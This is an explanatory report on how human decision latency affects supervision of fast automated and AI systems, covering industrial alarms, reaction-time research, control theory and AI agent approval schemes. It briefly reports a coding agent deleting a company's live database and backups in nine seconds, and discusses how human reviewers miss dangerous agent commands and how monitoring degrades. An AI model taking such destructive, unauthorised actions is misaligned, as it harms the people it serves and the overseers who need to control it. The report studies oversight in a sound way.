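# Human Decision Latency in Time-Critical AI Systems: Evidence from Trading, Industrial Control and Other Fast Domains

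## What is human decision latency, and when does it matter?

Human decision latency is the time from when a situation requires a decision to when a person's decision takes effect. It matters wherever people supervise machines that act faster than they can, including automated trading systems, chemical and nuclear plants, vehicles, aircraft and, more recently, AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by running software tools).

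Stock trading is an extreme case. Trading firms' computers race one another to trade on a price that has just gone out of date. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found that such races happen about once a minute for each stock in London's FTSE 100 index, and that their most common length is 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Even a supervisor with a finger on a stop button needs a fraction of a second to react, long enough for thousands of these races to run one after another. A firm that made the supervisor approve each order would lose every race. The supervisor can still stop later orders, or decide beforehand what the computer may do.

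Whether the delay does harm depends on how long the person takes and on how long the situation allows.

### The parts of the delay

Suppose a pump fails in a chemical plant. A sensor has to detect the change, and the signal has to reach the control room. An operator has to notice the alarm, understand what has gone wrong, choose a response and carry it out. The valve or standby pump then takes time to respond. Decision latency is the total time all these stages take.

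Network latency is the part of the delay spent carrying signals between machine and person. It hardly matters inside a control room, but it can matter when someone is advising a driverless car from another city. A better connection reduces network latency but doesn't change how long the person takes to think.

Safety engineers divide the same sequence in slightly different ways. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2012 guidelines on operator reliability during plant fires use three parts: the delay before operators acknowledge the cue, the time for cognition (detection, diagnosis and decision), and the time for execution, which includes walking to the equipment, collecting tools and putting on protective gear. A separate NRC review of research on cognition lists detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, plus teamwork. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and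 Harrow, 2016) uses the formula "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act" for process plants.

The division is useful because a remedy for one part does nothing for the others. If an alarm sounds when a tank runs low, the NRC counts the time the tank takes to drain to that level as part of the delay, and operator training can't shorten it. Misleading instrument readings lengthen the diagnosis instead. With AI systems, the problem may start even earlier. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the relevant cues can be hidden, late or scattered across several systems, and that the interval between a cue and the failure it precedes limits what an overseer can do in time.

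### The time budget

The time budget is the time available before a decision can no longer change the outcome. Engineers can often calculate it without reference to any person. One NRC study simulated accidents in a two-loop pressurized water reactor, including a loss of coolant, to find how late an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria. In that study, the operators needed less time than the budget allowed.

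Latency and the time budget must be measured from the same moment, and it is easy to get this wrong. If the budget starts with the accident, latency must include the wait for the alarm. If the budget starts with the alarm, that wait must be subtracted from the time available. In an example from the NRC guidelines, the window is six hours and the cue comes at 90 minutes, which leaves four and a half hours. The quickest crews take 15 to 20 minutes to align a valve by hand, and every crew takes less than 35. Even the slowest crew finishes with hours to spare, so a more exact figure is unnecessary.

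Akintoye and Harrow describe a plant for making para-xylene, a petrochemical, where a 20-minute operator response would be too slow, though it is fast enough in the reactor example. They simulated three faults: an overheating compressor, rising pressure in a distillation column and a falling liquid level. For each, they measured the time between the alarm and the equipment reaching its limit. The industry's alarm guidance recommends allowing an operator at least 20 to 30 minutes to respond to a safety alarm. All three times were well below that, so the designers could not count the alarms as a layer of protection.

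Some time budgets have no hard deadline. A faulty trading program, for example, may start losing money in its first second and lose more with each further second of delay.

### In the loop and on the loop

The harm from a late decision also depends on what the machine does in the meantime. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They draw the line between a system that carries out its suggestion if the person approves and one that acts unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. The two might look similar on a screen, but if the operator has left the desk, the approval system does nothing, while the veto system acts once the time runs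 out.

A slow person in the loop therefore causes missed or late actions, and a slow person on the loop lets wrong actions go uncorrected. Which is worse depends on whether the machine can wait safely. A car in the fast lane, unlike a parked one, cannot.

In practice people fill four roles, and delay enters each of them differently.

When a person must approve each action, the machine has to wait once per action. In the procedure that *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes for AI agents, the software pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes. The paper warns that reviews get worse when requests come too often or under time pressure. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this form of control "strongest and slowest" and adds that it turns into rubber-stamping as the volume grows. There can be many waits. *Dependable Long-Horizon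 LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey of 86 deployed agent systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

A system that works alone until it needs help waits for people less often, but each wait may last longer, because the person has been busy with something else and must first learn the situation. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's coding agent Claude Code, the agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it did so more often than users interrupted it. This arrangement also adds a delay before the system asks for help. Anthropic cautions that its agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

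When a person watches an AI system and intervenes only if needed, the system keeps acting throughout the person's decision latency. Anthropic's users take on this role more often as they gain experience. They let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions when new and in over 40% after 750 sessions, while their interruptions rise from 5% of turns to around 9%. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Watching suits work that people can undo, and Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public programming interface were irreversible. Those few actions can do serious damage. In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, which makes car-rental software, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups with one command in nine seconds, according to Computing's *AI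 coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* noted that the cloud provider's interface required no confirmation. A person watching would have had almost no opportunity to intervene.

**Setting limits in advance.** When a person sets the machine's limits before it runs, their decision adds nothing to its response time. Baum and Laux use the example of automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to correct in the moment, though a person may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand. If the limits are wrong, however, the machine keeps applying them until somebody notices and changes them, which can take weeks. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who reviewed a weekly sample of an AI learning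 assistant's conversations with 159 students. The tutors' comments led to only one update of the model in three months, partly because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments first.

At the shortest timescales, people can only set limits for the system. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) describes how the CMS experiment at the Large Hadron Collider uses learned models to pick out unusual particle collisions. The models process 40 million collisions a second and have a few microseconds to assess each one. Physicists can never recover a collision that the system rejects. The table compares this case with slower ones.

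| Time budget | Example | Learned or fixed rules | What a person can do | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few microseconds | Keeping or discarding a particle collision | Learned | Set limits in advance | *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* |
| About a second or less | Automatic emergency braking | Varies by car | Set limits in advance | Baum and Laux |
| Nine seconds | A coding agent deleting a database and its backups | Learned | Approve or refuse beforehand | Computing |
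| 20 to 30 minutes | The least time that guidance allows for answering a safety alarm | Fixed rules | Watch and intervene | Akintoye and Harrow |
| Four and a half hours | Aligning a reactor valve by hand after the cue | Fixed rules | Intervene, with time to check | NRC |

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Arguments for giving machines more freedom tend to conflate three claims: that people are slower than machines, that their slowness makes the outcome worse, and that removing them would make it better. In *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article, Vorwerck (2026) calls human review of every command "the bottleneck" once an agent's sessions last for hours. Review may well limit how much work gets done, but this does not show that waiting makes the finished work worse, or that the work would be as safe without the reviewer.

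Timing a person and a machine on the same task is enough to show whether the person is slower. People are obviously slower in trading and particle physics, but this is less obvious with AI agents. The longest turns in Anthropic's data, about one in a thousand, ran for more than 45 minutes, and a person can answer a permission prompt in far less time.

To show that slowness worsens the outcome, investigators must compare cases that differ only in the delay, with the same person, information and choice. Experimenters can do this by adding a delay. Accident records seldom allow such a comparison, because operators who decided late were often also confused or had a broken instrument, and might have been just as wrong had they decided earlier. Investigators must also show that an earlier decision would have fallen within the time budget. In some cases, the extra time may have improved the decision,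 and with it the outcome.

To show that removing the person would help, a study must compare the whole system with and without them, counting both the errors people catch and the errors they add. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment of roughly this kind. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and, partway through each session, swapped a plainly dangerous command into one permission prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic check using a learned classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

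This is good evidence that routine human approval is a poor safeguard, at least among testers working in a staged environment and not on their own code. It is not evidence about latency, because the testers failed through inattention, and approving faster would have let the same command through. The classifier took over the routine approvals, but the person still answers requests for help, since the agent returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the study, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier works better than constant manual approval but observes that it still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

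Experiments like this one, on learned models, make up a small part of the record. Gaube and colleagues note that much of what researchers know about people and fast machines comes from decades of work on automation in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Much of that automation followed fixed rules. Findings about how long people take to notice an alarm or walk to a valve should still apply reasonably well, but diagnosing a problem with today's AI may take longer than the older figures suggest. An operator can learn the ways in which a rule-based controller fails and can often look up what it will do next. Gaube and colleagues describe today's AI as opaque and probabilistic, with behaviour that can change over time and problems that sometimes show only across many cases.

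## How fast are human decisions, and how much do they vary?

Psychologists have timed human responses since the late nineteenth century, mostly in tasks much simpler than supervising a machine. In a typical experiment a person watches a screen and presses a button when something appears. The test program follows fixed rules, so these experiments are not direct evidence about AI, but they give a lower limit on decision latency and show what makes it vary.

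### Simple and choice reactions

Simple reaction time is the time a person takes to make one known response to one expected signal. For *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time* (2015), Woods, Wyma and colleagues tested 1,469 adults in New Zealand. In each of 120 trials, participants pressed a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared. The average response took 231 milliseconds (ms), or 213 ms excluding delays in the screen and mouse. The researchers used a separate tapping test to measure how long each person needed just to press the button. Subtracting that time left about 131 ms for detecting the bull's-eye.

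Earlier computer-based studies reported averages from 233 to nearly 400 ms. Equipment probably explains part of that range, since slow screens, mice and software can add as much as 100 ms.

People react faster to sound than to sight. In *Long-term effects of mild traumatic brain injuries to oculomotor tracking performances*, the healthy comparison group had a median reaction time of 250 ms to a visual signal and 209 ms to an auditory one. An audible alarm may therefore save about 40 ms over a visual one if the person is waiting for it.

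In a choice reaction task, the person must also identify the signal and pick the matching response. A companion paper, *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* (Woods, Wyma and colleagues, 2015), reports such a test on 1,466 people from the same pool of volunteers. They pressed one button for a blue P and the other for an orange P, a blue F or an orange F. The average response took 550 ms, more than twice as long as the simple reaction, and 6.5% of responses were wrong. The program presented letters faster after correct answers, which probably kept the error rate up. People took about 50 ms longer to respond to letters that shared the blue P's colour or shape than to the orange F, which shared neither.

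In *Heterogeneous Indicators of Cognitive Performance and Performance Variability Across the Lifespan*, Rutter, Vahia and colleagues (2020) ran both kinds of test on a public website. Their choice task was harder because people had to find the arrow whose colour differed from the rest and report its direction.

| Task | People | Mean time | Spread of one person's times (standard deviation) | Source |
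|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press when a bull's-eye appears | 1,469 | 231 ms | 40 ms | Woods and colleagues |
| Press when "wait" changes to "go" | 10,060 | 318 ms | 104 ms | Rutter and colleagues |
| Tell a blue P from three other letters | 1,466 | 550 ms | 162 ms | Woods and colleagues |
| Give the direction of the odd-coloured arrow | 10,060 | 919 ms | 246 ms | Rutter and colleagues |

As the task gets harder, people become less consistent as well as slower. A person who averages 550 ms will quite often take 700.

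### More options take longer

In 1952 the psychologist Hick reported that choice reaction time rises with the logarithm of the number of options. *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes* gives the modern form of this rule, the Hick-Hyman law:

$$T = T_0 + a \log_2 N$$

Here *N* is the number of equally likely options, *T*₀ is the time for seeing the signal and moving the hand, and *a* is the time that each doubling of the options adds. If *T*₀ is 200 ms and *a* is 150 ms, a response takes 350 ms with two options (log₂ 2 = 1) and 650 ms with eight (log₂ 8 = 3), so quadrupling the options less than doubles the total time. It is as if the person halved the options at each step, which takes one step for two options and three for eight. Hick's original version used log(*N* + 1) and no constant, so going from two to eight options exactly doubles the time.

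The law has exceptions. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005), in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name codes*, point out that eye movements don't slow down as the number of options grows. The effect of practice matters more for control room design. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* reports that training shortens choice reaction times, and that the number of options stops making a difference in well-trained people. An operator who has drilled eight emergency responses may choose among them about as quickly as among two, but drills can't provide this benefit in a situation nobody foresaw.

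### Two decisions close together

A supervisor who is still dealing with one alarm will respond late to the next. Experimenters study this by presenting two signals in quick succession, each needing its own response. The closer together the signals come, the longer the second response takes, while the first hardly changes. Psychologists call the delay the psychological refractory period.

*The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* sets out the usual explanation for why people respond late to the second of two signals in quick succession. People can perceive two signals at once, and can often carry out two movements at once, but they can select only one response at a time. Suppose that perceiving a signal takes 100 ms and selecting a response takes 300 ms, so the person finishes selecting the first response 400 ms after the first signal. If the second signal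 arrives at 100 ms, they have perceived it by 200 ms but can't start selecting a response until 400 ms, which delays the second response by 200 ms. If the second signal arrives at 300 ms or later, there is no delay.

Real delays can be longer than this. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* puts them at half a second or more even when the first task is just a button press, and calculates that a car travelling at 30 miles an hour would go about 7 metres further before braking. Researchers disagree about whether the limit is built into the brain or people choose to do the tasks one at a time (*Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts*). If it is a choice, training or rearranging the work might shorten the delay.

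The decisions in these experiments take a fraction of a second. When the first decision takes minutes, the second may have to wait much longer. However, a person then also has time to switch between the two, which the simple model does not include.

### Why the slow tail matters more than the mean

People can't respond much faster than their usual speed, but they can respond much more slowly. A graph of one person's reaction times therefore tends to have a long tail on the slow side. The ex-Gaussian distribution fits this shape well. It treats each reaction time as the sum of two random parts. The first comes from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The second comes from an exponential distribution with mean τ, so it is usually short and occasionally very long. *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* gives the mean and variance of the total:

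$$\text{mean} = \mu + \tau, \qquad \text{variance} = \sigma^2 + \tau^2$$

Take a person with μ = 400 ms, σ = 50 ms and τ = 150 ms. Their mean is 550 ms and their standard deviation is 158 ms, close to the figures in Woods and colleagues' choice task. Now suppose that the time budget is one second. For a budget *t* well above μ, the miss probability, meaning the chance that the decision comes too late, is approximately

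$$P(T > t) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{t-\mu}{\tau} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau^2}\right)$$

This works out at 1.9%, or about one decision in 50. Assuming a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give 0.2%, which is too low by a factor of nine.

By the same formula, reducing the person's typical time by 50 ms, so that μ falls to 350, lowers the miss probability from 1.9% to 1.4%. Reducing τ by 50 ms to 100, which shortens the tail, lowers it from 1.9% to 0.3%. Both changes lower the mean by 50 ms, so reporting only the mean would hide the difference between them.

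This second kind of change occurs in experiments. In *Audio-motor but not visuo-motor temporal recalibration speeds up sensory processing*, one group of reaction times had a τ of 20.2 ms after normal feedback and 14.7 ms after delayed feedback, while μ differed by just over 1 ms.

The slow tail is common but not universal. *Variable rather than extreme slow reaction times distinguish brain states* analysed 21,406 people who pressed a key whenever they saw a picture of a city, and 11,291 of them had the longer tail on the fast side. Measuring the distribution for the task at hand is therefore safer than assuming one. A curve fitted to laboratory responses also won't cover an operator who has fallen asleep or left the room.

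### Why hurrying people raises errors

A person can usually answer faster by accepting more mistakes. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick choices between two answers, explains why.

In the model, a person gathers evidence until they have enough to commit themselves. Picture a point that starts midway between two boundaries, one for each answer. The point moves a little at every instant, and *Semantic influences on object detection* writes the movement as

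$$dy = v\,dt + dn$$

The first term is a steady push towards the correct answer. Its strength *v*, the drift rate, is higher when the evidence is clearer or the person takes it in faster. The second term is random noise, which can push the point either way. When the point reaches a boundary, the person gives that boundary's answer. The response time is the time the point takes to get there plus a "non-decision time" for seeing the signal and moving the hand.

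When people accumulate evidence for longer, the noise mostly cancels out and the steady drift takes them to the correct decision boundary. If they accumulate it only briefly, a run of noise in the wrong direction can take them to the wrong boundary first. Telling people to hurry moves the boundaries closer together, so they decide sooner but are more likely to make this kind of error.

von Krause and Radev (2022), in *Mental speed is high until age 60*, provide realistic values. They fitted the model to 1.2 million people who had sorted words and pictures into categories in an online test. In the harder version of the test the average drift rate was 1.58, the boundaries were 1.91 apart and the non-decision time was 0.38 seconds. If *a* is the distance between the boundaries and the noise has its conventional strength of 1, the standard formulas are

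$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{va}}, \qquad \text{mean decision time} = \frac{a}{2v}\tanh\left(\frac{va}{2}\right)$$

The middle row of the table shows what the formulas predict from those averages. The predicted time of 0.93 seconds is close to the 1.00 seconds that participants averaged on correct answers. The other rows show predictions for the same person when hurrying and when taking extra care.

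| Distance between boundaries | Mean response time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (half) | 0.57 s | 18% |
| 1.91 (average) | 0.93 s | 4.7% |
| 3.82 (double) | 1.58 s | 0.2% |

Hurrying saves about a third of a second here and nearly quadruples the errors. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the time budget. A careful person usually responds too late if the budget is 0.7 seconds, but if it is ten seconds, hurrying adds errors with no benefit.

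Some ways of deciding faster don't reduce accuracy. *A reinforcement learning diffusion decision model for value-based decisions* notes that people make easier choices both faster and more accurately, because evidence for the better option builds up faster. A clearer display might help an operator in the same way. *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy* found that reward also improved both.

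### Age, expectation and fatigue

Older people respond more slowly, mainly when they have to choose. Woods and colleagues found that each year of age added 0.55 ms to a simple reaction and 2.8 ms to a choice, or 22 ms and 112 ms over 40 years. More than 80% of the slowing in the choice task arose between detecting the letter and moving the finger, so the cause seems to be slower thinking.

von Krause and Radev's much larger sample points to another explanation. Average response times in their data rose from about age 20, but the drift rate, their measure of mental speed, stayed roughly level until about 60. Before that age, people slowed down because they set their boundaries further apart and needed more time for seeing and moving. The two results are compatible, since Woods and colleagues' subtraction method counts extra caution as thinking time. Rutter and colleagues also found that older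 people were more accurate, as one would expect if they were being more careful. In *Mental speed across the life-span*, a plain-language account of the 1.2-million-person study, the researchers caution that they compared people of different ages on a single task and did not follow anyone as they aged.

These age effects are small for supervision work. A 60-year-old operator is about a tenth of a second slower than a 20-year-old in the choice task and may make fewer mistakes.

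Expectation affects reaction time even in the simplest task. Woods and colleagues varied the interval between one bull's-eye and the next from 1 to 1.8 seconds, and people were roughly 15% slower after the shortest interval, when they were least ready. Participants knew that the next signal was less than two seconds away, whereas an operator may wait hours for an alarm. Operators therefore probably react more slowly than people do in the laboratory.

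Average times rose from 228 ms in the first 20 trials of the four-minute test to 237 ms in the last 20 as people tired. Lost sleep has a larger effect, much of it in the slowest responses. Sleep researchers use a simple reaction test, the psychomotor vigilance task, and count any response of 500 ms or longer as a lapse. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, that even a three-minute version of the test detects moderate to large effects of sleep loss.

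### The decline of attention in long watches

A person on the loop spends most of the time watching for something that rarely happens, and people get worse at this fairly quickly. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a test around a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps and occasionally took a double step, which the watcher had to report. Detections declined after the first half hour of a watch that lasted more than two hours, and according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* even highly motivated people struggled to keep going without mistakes.

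Mackworth also tested remedies. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, while urging people to pay special attention had no effect. In other early experiments, watchers also became slower to respond to the signals they caught. In one, reaction times rose over a watch of 40 to 50 minutes and recovered after an interruption, and a longer interruption helped more.

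Researchers still argue about what declines. Watchers may lose sensitivity, becoming less able to tell a real signal from a harmless event. Or they may adopt a stricter criterion, seeing the signal as well as before but needing more certainty before reporting it. Reviewers in the 1970s mostly attributed the decline to a stricter criterion. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had usually fallen too. The average drop between the first and last part of a watch was about 0.7 times the typical random variation in the scores (an effect size of 0.71).

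Klein and Feltmate are not convinced that this settles the question. Watchers in many of these studies gave so few false alarms that estimates of sensitivity are unreliable. Also, someone who daydreams through part of a watch reports fewer real signals and fewer false ones, which looks statistically much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology but say its cause is an open problem.

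The remedy depends on the cause. Feedback or a lower penalty for false alarms might help a watcher who sees the warning sign but hesitates, while one who has stopped looking needs an alert or a shorter shift.

Missing a signal is also worse than reacting slowly to it, because the decision latency then lasts until the signal recurs or somebody else notices the problem. The time budget may have run out long before that. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, which may be a similar decline, although they were answering prompts and not searching for a faint signal.

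### From pressing a button to diagnosing a fault

Reaction times carry over well to a few real tasks, such as hitting a stop button after an expected warning. Most supervision involves more than that, and people take longer to respond in realistic settings. *Ageing modulates the effects of scene complexity on visual search* measured how long people in a virtual environment took to select an object they knew they were looking for, after first looking at it. Younger adults averaged 0.84 seconds in moderately cluttered scenes, and older adults averaged 1.61 seconds in the most cluttered ones.

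Someone facing an unfamiliar fault doesn't know what they are looking for and has no fixed list of options, so the *N* in the Hick-Hyman law is undefined. They also have to decide which instrument or log to check next, whereas the drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence arrives on its own. Some of what they find may be misleading. For example, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes how security analysts who watch computer networks investigate alerts one at a time, most of which turn out to be false.

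Alarm guidance allows a plant operator 20 minutes, more than 2,000 times the 550 ms of the letter task. Cutting 100 ms from the operator's reaction time would make no noticeable difference, but a clearer alarm message might save minutes.

The general patterns are more likely than the numbers to hold for slower decisions such as diagnosis. Diagnosis times very likely have a long slow tail too, and hurried diagnosis is very likely less accurate. But the formulas come from much quicker decisions. *Performance-contingent reward increases the use of congruent distracting information* notes that researchers typically apply the drift-diffusion model to very fast two-way choices, and cites a task lasting several seconds as an exception. The model is therefore unsuitable for predicting how often a crew with 20 minutes to diagnose a leak will get it wrong. To find that out, researchers have to time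 people doing the job itself, as they do when they measure drivers' takeover times or plant operators' response curves.

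## How does delay turn into lost performance?

Delay can reduce performance in several ways, so measuring how long a decision takes doesn't show how much harm the delay does. A decision may arrive after its deadline, or a late correction may make an oscillating system swing further. A person or an AI agent may choose the right action for a situation that has already changed. When one team looks after many machines, requests can pile up before anyone reads them. Each problem needs a different mathematical model, and solving one doesn't necessarily solve the others.

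### Missed deadlines

To calculate the miss probability for whole crews, the NRC recommends a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve. An analysis by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) had found that this shape fitted recorded completion times in nuclear plants best. Like many reaction times, crews' times have a long slow tail. For a response time *T* with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and a time budget *B*,

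$$P(T > B) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln B - \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma^2 = \ln\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{m^2}\right), \qquad \mu = \ln m - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*.

Suppose two operators both average 2.5 seconds and have a budget of 4 seconds. The first, with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds, misses about 0.7% of deadlines, while the second, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, misses about 13%. The second operator's median time is shorter, 2.14 seconds against 2.45, so he would look quicker in a casual comparison despite missing nearly 20 times as many deadlines.

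The time budget can vary too, because a leak may be larger or a tank fuller than the engineers assumed. The NRC therefore averages the miss probability over all the budgets that might occur:

$$P_t = \int_0^\infty \left(1 - F_{\text{required}}(t)\right) f_{\text{available}}(t)\, dt$$

Here *F* is the chance that the crew has finished by time *t*, and *f* describes how likely each budget is. If the steady operator's budget still averages 4 seconds but has a standard deviation of 1 second, her miss probability rises from 0.7% to about 7%. The NRC warns that using a single figure for the time available makes the result too low. Similarly, Jefferson, Coles and colleagues (2024) note in *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* that a single estimate of the time required can hide the risk from differences between crews.

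Engineers can estimate the curve by asking experienced staff how long half of all crews would need for a task and how long 95% would need. In a hypothetical NRC example, half of crews can start using a portable generator within 30 minutes and 95% within 40. A log-normal curve through those points gives a chance of about 1% of missing a 45-minute time limit and about 19% of missing a 35-minute one.

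The NRC keeps lateness apart from error. If *P*c is the chance that a crew with enough time gets the task wrong, the total chance of failure is

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

For example, if a crew has a 2% chance of error (*P*c) and a 5% chance of lateness (*P*t), it fails 6.9% of the time. The NRC calculates *P*t assuming that people work at a normal pace, so it counts mistakes made under time pressure in *P*c. Telling a crew to hurry may therefore lower *P*t but raise *P*c, while a larger time budget can lower both.

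### Late corrections and instability

Some systems need a continuous stream of corrections, as when a driver steers along a lane. Each correction should push against the current error. If the system is swinging back and forth, a late push arrives at the wrong point in the swing. Engineers express this lateness as a phase lag, where a full swing is 360 degrees:

$$\text{phase lag} = 360^\circ \times f \times \tau$$

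If a system swings once per second (1 Hz), a delay of 250 ms adds 90 degrees of phase lag, so each correction comes a quarter of a swing late. When the total lag reaches 180 degrees, a correction meant to stop the swing reinforces it.

Designers leave a phase margin, which is the extra lag a control loop can absorb before its swings stop dying away. They measure it at the frequency where the correction is as strong as the error that prompted it. For example, a loop with a 60-degree margin at 1 Hz tolerates an extra delay of 60/360 of a second, or about 167 ms, which is shorter than a simple human reaction time. With the same margin, a process that swings once an hour tolerates ten minutes, because the allowed delay is still one-sixth of a cycle.

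Gentler corrections lower the critical frequency and let the system tolerate more delay, but they also let each disturbance last longer. If the system is unstable without intervention, corrections that are too gentle will fail to stabilize it.

Balancing a stick on a fingertip is the usual physical example. A short stick falls faster than a long one, so it is harder to balance. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, model a person who responds to the stick's tilt and speed as they were *τ* seconds earlier. In this model, no choice of response keeps a stick upright if it is shorter than

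$$L_{\text{crit}} = \tfrac{3}{4}\, g\, \tau^2$$

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For illustration, a delay of 0.27 seconds gives a minimum length of 54 cm, and doubling the delay quadruples it to more than 2 metres.

The researchers tested the rule on 27 people, who used a mouse to balance a simulated stick that followed fixed physical laws. Participants' reaction delay averaged 270 ms, the equipment added 122 ms, and the researchers added up to 300 ms more in 50 ms steps. At each step, they looked for the shortest stick the person could keep within 20 degrees of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five tries. The square rule fitted the results well for 21 of the 27 people.

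Only the delay changed between steps, so it very likely caused the extra difficulty. But the participants were all novices with about an hour's experience, and skilled balancers might do better.

Everyone needed a longer stick than the formula predicts. The formula gives the length at which only one exact strength of response works, and people are not that precise. In one example the researchers calculated, allowing for a 10% error in the response to tilt raises the minimum length from about 0.7 to 1.7 metres. Delay thus reduces the room for error even before it makes control impossible.

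Leong and Doyle (2016), in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing*, derive a limit that holds however cleverly the person or machine responds. If a small tilt would grow at rate *p* when nobody corrects it, errors in observing the stick get amplified, in the worst case, by at least

$$e^{\tau p}$$

For a light stick 1.5 metres long, *p* is about 3.1 per second, so a delay of 0.3 seconds gives a factor of 2.6. In a system whose errors take 70 seconds to double, *p* is about 0.01, and even a ten-second delay gives a factor of only 1.1.

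A poor view of the system can hurt performance more than the delay does. Leong and Doyle show that balancing a stick gets harder when a person looks too far down it, where some of its movements are hard to see. By their formula, looking half a metre above the hand raises the factor from 2.6 to about 15. A supervisor with the wrong instrument on screen might therefore gain more from a better display than from a faster response.

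### Acting on old information

Delay can also do harm in stable systems, because the situation may have changed by the time an action takes effect. Researchers study this with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an AI agent that learns by trial and error. At each step, the system is in some state, the agent picks an action, the system moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. The basic model assumes that the agent sees the current state and acts immediately.

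With a delay of *Δ* steps, each new action has to wait behind the ones already chosen. The agent must keep track of them, much as someone using a shower with a long pipe must remember how far they have already turned the tap. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that the last observed state, together with the list of pending actions, contains everything the agent can know. The number of combinations is

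$$|S| \times |A|^{\Delta}$$

where |*S*| is the number of states and |*A*| the number of actions. A small illustrative problem with 1,000 states and four actions has about a million combinations at a delay of five steps and a billion at ten.

The mathematics is the same whether the agent sees the state late or its command arrives late. *Belief-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning for Delay-Robust Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2003 proof that delayed action is a special case of delayed observation. The same model can therefore describe a remote operator with a slow video feed and one with a slow command link.

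The huge number of combinations makes a good strategy hard to learn, but it doesn't measure how much reward the delay costs. Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022), in *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, put a limit on that cost. They compare an expert that acts without delay with a delayed agent that imitates it by averaging the expert's choices over the states the system might now be in. The agent's loss of total reward is at most

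$$\frac{2\,\Delta\, L_T\, L_Q\, L_\pi}{1-\gamma}$$

*L*T is how far the system can be expected to move in one step. *L*π is how sharply the expert's choice changes from one state to the next, and *L*Q is how much a different choice changes the reward. The discount factor *γ* sets how much future rewards count. Suppose the reward at each step is at most 1 and *γ* is 0.9, so the total discounted reward can't exceed 10. With *L*T = 0.01 and *L*Q = *L*π = 1, a delay of five steps loses at most 1, or a tenth of the maximum, and a delay of ten steps loses at most 2.

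This bound grows in proportion to the delay even if the system is perfectly predictable, which is too pessimistic. Liotet and colleagues therefore give another that replaces the delay with uncertainty:

$$\frac{2\,L_Q\, L_\pi}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average uncertainty about the current state}$$

Uncertainty here means the standard deviation of the current state, given everything the agent knows. The researchers also prove that for some problems, every delayed strategy loses at least the amount this formula gives when the 2 is replaced with 0.8. The loss therefore comes from not knowing the system's current state, so a long delay in a predictable system may do less harm than a short one in an erratic system.

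Prediction helps because it reduces that uncertainty. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) gave a game-playing agent a learned model of its surroundings to help it cope with human-like action delay. Starting from the last state it saw, the agent predicts the effect of each pending action in order, oldest first, and then chooses a new action for the state it expects. The researchers compare this to how people catch a baseball by anticipating where it will be.

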